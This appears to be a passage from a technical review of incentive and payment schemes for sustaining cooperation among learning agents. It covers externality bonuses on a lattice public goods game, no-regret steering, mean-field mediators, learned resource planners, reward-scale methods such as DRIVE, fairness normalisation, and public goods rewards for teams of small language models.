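The planner needs information about how an agent's behaviour currently affects others, but not about how the agent learns. In some settings it doesn't need the agent's private costs either. For example, if each household's inconvenience depends only on its own schedule, that inconvenience appears in both terms of the externality and cancels, leaving only the effect on shared costs.

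A more common approach is to adjust payments in whichever direction lowers the social cost at equilibrium. Maheshwari and colleagues give a routing example with two roads where nearly all the points at which this method settles are inefficient. The method can stall wherever a small change in payment doesn't change what anyone does. The same problem arises in the lattice game at r = 3.6, where raising a bonus from 0 to 0.1 leaves everybody defecting, so a planner who looks only at the response would see no reason to raise it further.

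### The externality on the lattice

On the lattice, each of a cooperator's five pools pays r/5 to each of the four other members, so its contribution gives others 4r in all. This amount is the same whether nobody else cooperates or everybody does. Matching it requires a flat bonus of 4r per cooperator, which makes the payoff gap

r − 5 + 4r = 5(r − 1)

An agent then gains by cooperating whenever r is above 1, which is when contributions create more than they use up. This calculation gives no reason for a bonus that peaks when half the population cooperates.

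At r = 3.6 the matching bonus is 14.4, about ten times the 1.4 needed to make cooperating more rewarding than defecting. If the planner starts from zero and closes 1% of the remaining gap at each update, the bonus passes 1.4 after 11 updates and universal defection stops being stable. This happens even if every agent is still defecting, because the externality doesn't depend on what they do.

The full bonus would cost more than the 13 units per agent that universal cooperation produces. An equal charge on every agent could fund it without changing the gap. Instead of paying the bonus, the planner could charge each defector 14.4, which gives the same gap and collects no money once everyone cooperates.

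The lattice example illustrates the rule, but the convergence theorem doesn't cover it. The total payoff is linear in the number of contributions, so the social cost isn't strictly convex. At a bonus of exactly 1.4, agents are indifferent between contributing and not contributing, so any cooperation rate is an equilibrium.

Convexity matters more in games where contributions are worth little until others contribute. In the earlier example of a group of five that needs three contributors, the externality peaks at intermediate cooperation but is zero when nobody contributes. A planner who followed it would offer no reward there, so universal defection would remain a resting point. In such a game, the planner has to aim for an outcome that it can't find by taking small steps.

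### Steering learners with payments that fade

In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2026) start from a target the planner has already chosen and assume only that the agents are no-regret learners. An agent's regret is the total reward it would have earned from the best single strategy in hindsight, minus what it actually earned. A no-regret learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average regret per round goes to zero.

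Zhang and colleagues call the planner a mediator. It knows the game and a limit on the agents' regret, but not their learning algorithms. After each round it sees their actions and may pay them, but it can't fine them. The target must be a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium of the original game. The mediator succeeds if play converges to the target and the average payment per round goes to zero.

For a game in which everyone moves once and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the payments are simple:

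- An agent that plays its target action while all the others play theirs receives a small amount, α.
- An agent that plays its target action while somebody else doesn't receives 1 + α.
- An agent that plays anything else receives nothing.

The extra 1 outweighs anything the agent could have gained from another action. When all the others play their target actions, the mediator doesn't need to pay it, because the target is already an equilibrium. The target action is therefore better by at least α whatever the others do, so no-regret learners must end up playing it almost all the time, and the mediator pays the extra 1 less and less often.

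A smaller α reduces payments but gives agents a weaker reason to comply. If regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, T, the best choice of α makes both the average payment and the average deviation from the target shrink in proportion to T^(−1/4). For two players whose regret is exactly √T, the guarantee reaches 0.1 only after about ten million rounds. This is the worst case, so many learners should converge much sooner.

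The total payment still grows without limit, roughly as T^(3/4). Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed total budget works in general, using a game in which two players can coordinate on either of two actions, A or B. The mediator wants B, but the players stay at A. To stop A from being an equilibrium in a given round, the mediator has to offer payments that would cost it more than half a unit if the players took them. With a total budget of 100 units, it can do this at most 200 times. The total regret of no-regret learners may keep growing as long as their average regret vanishes, so the players can return to A after each attempt and still count as no-regret learners.

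That result depends on the planner knowing so little about the learners. A planner who knew that agents followed replicator dynamics could pay them only until their cooperation rate passed the threshold, at a finite total cost.

On the plain lattice with r < 5, the planner can't phase out payments because universal cooperation isn't an equilibrium. With the fine from *LMFPPO-UBP*, universal cooperation is already stable at r = 4, where the payoff gap is 2g − 1 at cooperation rate g. Paying each cooperator an additional 2(1 − g) compensates them for the defectors around them and makes the gap 1 at every cooperation rate. The population then climbs from universal defection to universal cooperation, where the payment is zero. A falling bonus can therefore lead to universal cooperation if something else, such as the fine, sustains it.

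Games with several moves are harder because the mediator may see only the moves players actually made, not what they would have done in situations that never arose. Zhang and colleagues show that no constant cap on individual payments is then enough for every game. In one of their examples, everyone does best by hunting a stag together, but each player is safer hunting a hare. With n players, the mediator can reward stag hunting without also paying for it at the target only in situations that arise 1/n as often as the ones that tempt players toward hares, so the bonus must exceed n/2. Steering still works if the cap can rise over time, but the guarantee improves only as T^(−1/8). If the target requires players to randomise, the mediator may also have to recommend actions, because payments alone can fail.

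### Large populations with unknown rewards

A mediator that tracks every player's strategy can't handle 40,000 agents. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (Widmer, Huang and He, 2025) uses mean-field games, which model a very large population by its distribution of behaviour. The mediator observes that distribution after each round, along with the actions and noisy rewards of one randomly selected agent.

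In the simplest case, the agents have no rewards of their own, and the mediator knows which distributions are possible. It then pays each action according to how far its share of the population is below the target, plus a constant that keeps payments from being negative. This is a population-level signal in the strict sense. With two actions and universal cooperation as the target, the formula pays cooperators 2(1 − g) and defectors nothing, the same falling bonus as in the lattice example above. For a target of 70% cooperation, it pays cooperators 2(0.7 − g) when cooperation is below the target and defectors 2(g − 0.7) when it is above, which pushes the population toward the target from both sides.

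The harder case has unknown rewards and unknown rules for how an agent's actions change its situation. Widmer and colleagues make four main assumptions:

- An agent's regret is small over every stretch of rounds, and not only over the whole run. This is stronger than the no-regret condition, and it matters because the mediator changes its target as it learns.
- The population may affect an agent's rewards, but not how the agent moves from one situation to the next.
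- The true reward function belongs to a class that the mediator knows.
- The value that the mediator puts on the population's behaviour changes smoothly with that behaviour.

The mediator tries out targets that look promising given what it knows, and uses the results to narrow down the possibilities. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Widmer and colleagues bound the total shortfall from the best outcome over T rounds by

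√(T × [K × A(T) + D]) + √T

Here A(T) is the limit on the agents' regret, K is the number of times the mediator changes its target, and D reflects how hard the rewards are to learn. K grows only as the logarithm of T. For agents that learn by gradient descent and several common classes of reward functions, A(T) and D both grow about as fast as √T. The total shortfall then grows about as T^(3/4), so the average shortfall goes to zero. When the agents have no rewards of their own, D is zero and total payments also grow about as T^(3/4).

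Agents with rewards of their own may need permanent payments to stay at the target. Widmer and colleagues therefore compare the mediator's spending with a baseline that tops up every action to the highest reward in the game. Only the excess over this baseline fades. On the lattice at r = 3.6, the highest payoff is 14.4, for a lone defector among cooperators. Under the baseline, each agent would receive 1.4 at universal cooperation, the least that could sustain it, but 14.4 in a population of defectors. If the mediator overestimated the highest payoff by 10, it would pay every agent another 10 in every round. A policy with sub-linear excess can therefore still be very expensive. Widmer and colleagues acknowledge that cheaper baselines may exist.

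### Planners that learn how to divide resources

The payment rules described so far come from formulas. In *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, Oin, Zou and Wang (2026) trained a neural network to find a rule by trial and error. The rule had to divide shared resources among 50 agents on a network, without controlling whether they cooperated.

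Each agent has a stock of resources and a pool that it shares with its neighbours. A cooperator contributes to its own pool and its neighbours' pools. The pools grow by 50%, up to a limit that is higher when more members cooperate, and the planner divides their contents. Agents copy their neighbours under the Fermi rule. An agent whose stock falls too low can't cooperate, which Oin and colleagues call a poverty trap.

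Two simple rules for dividing each pool, equal shares and shares proportional to contributions, fail in different ways. A cooperator with four neighbours and a stock of 20 contributes 12.5. Under equal shares, it gets back only 3.75 of what its contribution produces, and cooperation fell to nearly zero. Under proportional shares, it gets back 18.75, more than it contributed. Yet cooperation stayed at only about half, because defectors received nothing and ran out of the resources they needed to start cooperating. Inequality was also high, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65 (0 means equal stocks, and values near 1 mean that a few agents hold almost everything).

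The learned planner receives the population's cooperation rate, average stock, average pool and Gini coefficient. It also receives each agent's figures and the network. Training rewards it for a high average stock. Over 200 steps on networks with a few highly connected hubs, it raised cooperation to nearly 100%, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3.

The planner needed a lot of help to learn this. Oin and colleagues used hand-written rules, called teachers, to run some of the training episodes, and in most versions they also trained the planner to imitate the teachers early on. The teachers included equal division, proportional division, and an interpolation rule that shifts between the two according to the state of the pool. The interpolation rule came from an earlier planner, which Koster and colleagues had trained in 2025 on human behaviour in small groups. The table shows the average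 over eight training runs.

| Teachers | Imitation | Cooperation | Runs above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 5% | 0 of 8 |
| Equal, proportional and interpolation | No | 24% | 0 of 8 |
| Equal and proportional | Yes | 61% | 0 of 8 |
| Equal, proportional and interpolation | Yes | 94% | 7 of 8 |

The planner improved on a good rule that people had supplied, but in these runs it never found one on its own. It also did worse outside its training conditions. When it ran for 20,000 steps on newly generated networks, cooperation rose and then fell on two of the four network types, while inequality increased.

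Oin and colleagues then approximated the planner's decisions with a simpler rule. It divides each pool using a mix of equal shares, proportional shares and a share kept by the central agent. The weights on these shares depend on the members' average stock and on how well connected the central agent is relative to the rest of the network. Proportional shares dominate in pools around agents with a moderate number of neighbours, but the division is more equal when resources are scarce. The rule divides pools around hubs more equally when they are rich, and poorly connected agents sometimes keep more for themselves.

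This rule kept cooperation high on all four network types over the full 20,000 steps. Its Gini coefficients were about 0.28, 0.21 and 0.05 on the three irregular types, almost the same as under full cooperation with equal division. The rule doesn't use the population's cooperation rate or any of the other three population-wide figures that the planner saw. In this game, knowing who was poor nearby was more useful than knowing how many agents cooperated overall. However, the agents copied their neighbours, so the rule still needs to be tested with agents that learn from their own rewards.

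### When rewards change in scale

A fixed incentive can stop working even if the dilemma stays the same. At r = 3.6, cooperating on the lattice loses 1.4 relative to defecting, so a flat bonus of 1.5 makes cooperating better by 0.1. If every payoff in the game rises by 10%, the loss grows to 1.54 and the whole population defects. The global cooperation constraint has the opposite weakness, because its thresholds shift when a constant is added to the payoffs but not when the payoffs are rescaled. An externality payment of 14.4 would still be large enough if payoffs rose tenfold, and the planner would also be raising it.

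*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* tests a method called DRIVE, in which agents adjust each other's training rewards. Take a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, and 0 and −3 when one agent defects against a cooperator. If the exploitation continues, the exchange works like this:

1. The defector is doing at least as well as it expected, so it reports its reward of 0.
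2. The exploited agent replies with the difference between its own average reward and that report, which is −3.
3. The defector adds −3 to its reward, and the exploited agent subtracts −3 from its own. They have now swapped payoffs.

After the swap, an agent facing a cooperator gets −1 by cooperating and −3 by defecting. Facing a defector, it gets 0 by cooperating and −2 by defecting. Cooperating is better in both cases, and multiplying all the rewards by 10 or adding 100 to each doesn't change this. MATE, an earlier method in which agents exchange a token of fixed value, needs a token worth at least 1 in this game and at least 10 when the rewards are multiplied by 10.

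The experiments used this game, two coin-collecting games for two and four agents, and an apple-harvesting game for twelve. With constant rewards, DRIVE and MATE did about equally well in the coin and harvesting games. The rewards then changed during training in one of four ways: a gradual fivefold rise, a decay to about 2% of their original size, jumps to between 10 and 14 times their original size, or large swings. Cooperation under MATE declined in every combination of game and reward change except the gradual rise in the harvesting game. DRIVE maintained cooperation throughout, apart from brief dips when the swings took rewards close to zero.

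DRIVE relies on comparisons between neighbours and uses no population-level signal. It also depends on honest reports, since an agent could send a false difference and impose an undeserved penalty. The proof covers only changes that affect every agent's rewards in the same way.

### Agents with unequal stakes

When agents receive different rewards for the same behaviour, a method that compares their rewards can penalise the wrong one. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) describe two prisoners, one of whom serves five extra years whatever happens because of a previous conviction. If that prisoner defects and the other cooperates, the defector serves five years and the cooperator three. A method that equalises raw rewards would treat the defector as the victim.

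Demir and colleagues found the same problem in learning agents. In a harvesting game for ten agents, half earned 0.5 per apple and half earned 1.5. Each agent could fire a beam that removed another from the game for 25 steps. One existing method, inequity aversion, lowers an agent's training reward when it earns less or more than others. Under this method, the low earners received such large penalties for falling behind that they stopped moving. A second method penalises an agent whose reward is out of balance with the others' average. Under that method, low earners aimed their beams at high earners, because removing them narrowed the gap.

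The solution is to rescale each agent's recent rewards so that 0 is the lowest reward that agent has seen so far and 1 is the highest. The prisoner who defects then scores 1 and the one who cooperates scores 0, which correctly identifies who exploited whom. Demir and colleagues also let the designer give influential agents a stronger social incentive, and had agents pass on estimates of rewards they couldn't observe directly. With these changes, the low earners no longer singled out the high earners, and both groups cooperated more. One weakness is that the range depends on the agent's experience. An agent that has experienced only mutual defection would score its best defecting rewards near 1, although cooperation could earn it far more.

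Unequal costs cause a different problem for a signal based on the cooperation rate. Suppose contributing to the lattice pools costs half the agents 4 and the other half 6, while the pools receive the same amount from each. At r = 3.6 the average loss from cooperating is still 1.4, but a flat bonus of 1.5 persuades only the first half, and cooperation stops at 50%. A planner who sees only the cooperation rate can't tell that one group always cooperates and the other never does. Raising everyone's bonus above 2.4 would bring in the second group, but it would give each member of the first about 2 more than needed. An externality payment would also bring in both groups, and the planner wouldn't need to know anyone's costs. The payment of 14.4 is more than either group needs, but an agent for whom contributing cost 20 would still rightly decline, since its contribution is worth only 18 to all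 the agents combined.

### Teams of language models

Liang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Everyone Contributes!*, apply a public goods reward to three small language models that work on a task in turn. Each sees either the previous model's output or all the earlier outputs. Training adjusts a separate policy for each model that guides how it generates its answer. An agent's reward has four parts:

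- a deduction for its own costs, such as the number of tokens it uses;
- a bonus that grows with the square of its own score;
- an equal share of ρ times the team's final score, where ρ is a constant;
- a penalty if the team's score is below a required level.

Liang and colleagues prove that, with suitable constants, the game has a single equilibrium in which every agent contributes. One of their conditions is that ρ exceeds the number of agents times the highest marginal cost of improving a score. An agent's share of the benefit from improving its score then covers the cost, provided that each point it gains adds a point to the team's score. This is equivalent to setting r above 5 in a group of five, which removes the dilemma. The proof also assumes that every agent's score is above some positive minimum, so no agent can contribute nothing.

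All three agents on the team receive the same score, which is the score of the last model's output. It reflects only that team's result, so it is population-wide only if those three agents are the entire population. It is more like the payoff from a single pool on the lattice than a cooperation rate measured across many groups.

The scheme raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems. A team of three different models that saw only the previous output scored 93% with the scheme and 79% without it. Three copies of the strongest model scored 94% and 77%. A single copy, given a few worked examples, scored 92%, so most of the gain came from bringing the team up to the level of its best member working alone. The order of the models affected accuracy even more than the reward did. Teams that ended with the smallest model scored 61% to 72%, while the others scored 90% to 96%.

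These figures measure correct answers, so they don't show whether any model had been free-riding. A team can fail even if every member tries hard, because the last one may make mistakes. A more direct test would set ρ too low for an agent's share to make up for its effort, remove the other bonuses, and check whether the earlier models put in less effort. Adding a signal computed over many such teams would then show whether the signal restores that effort.
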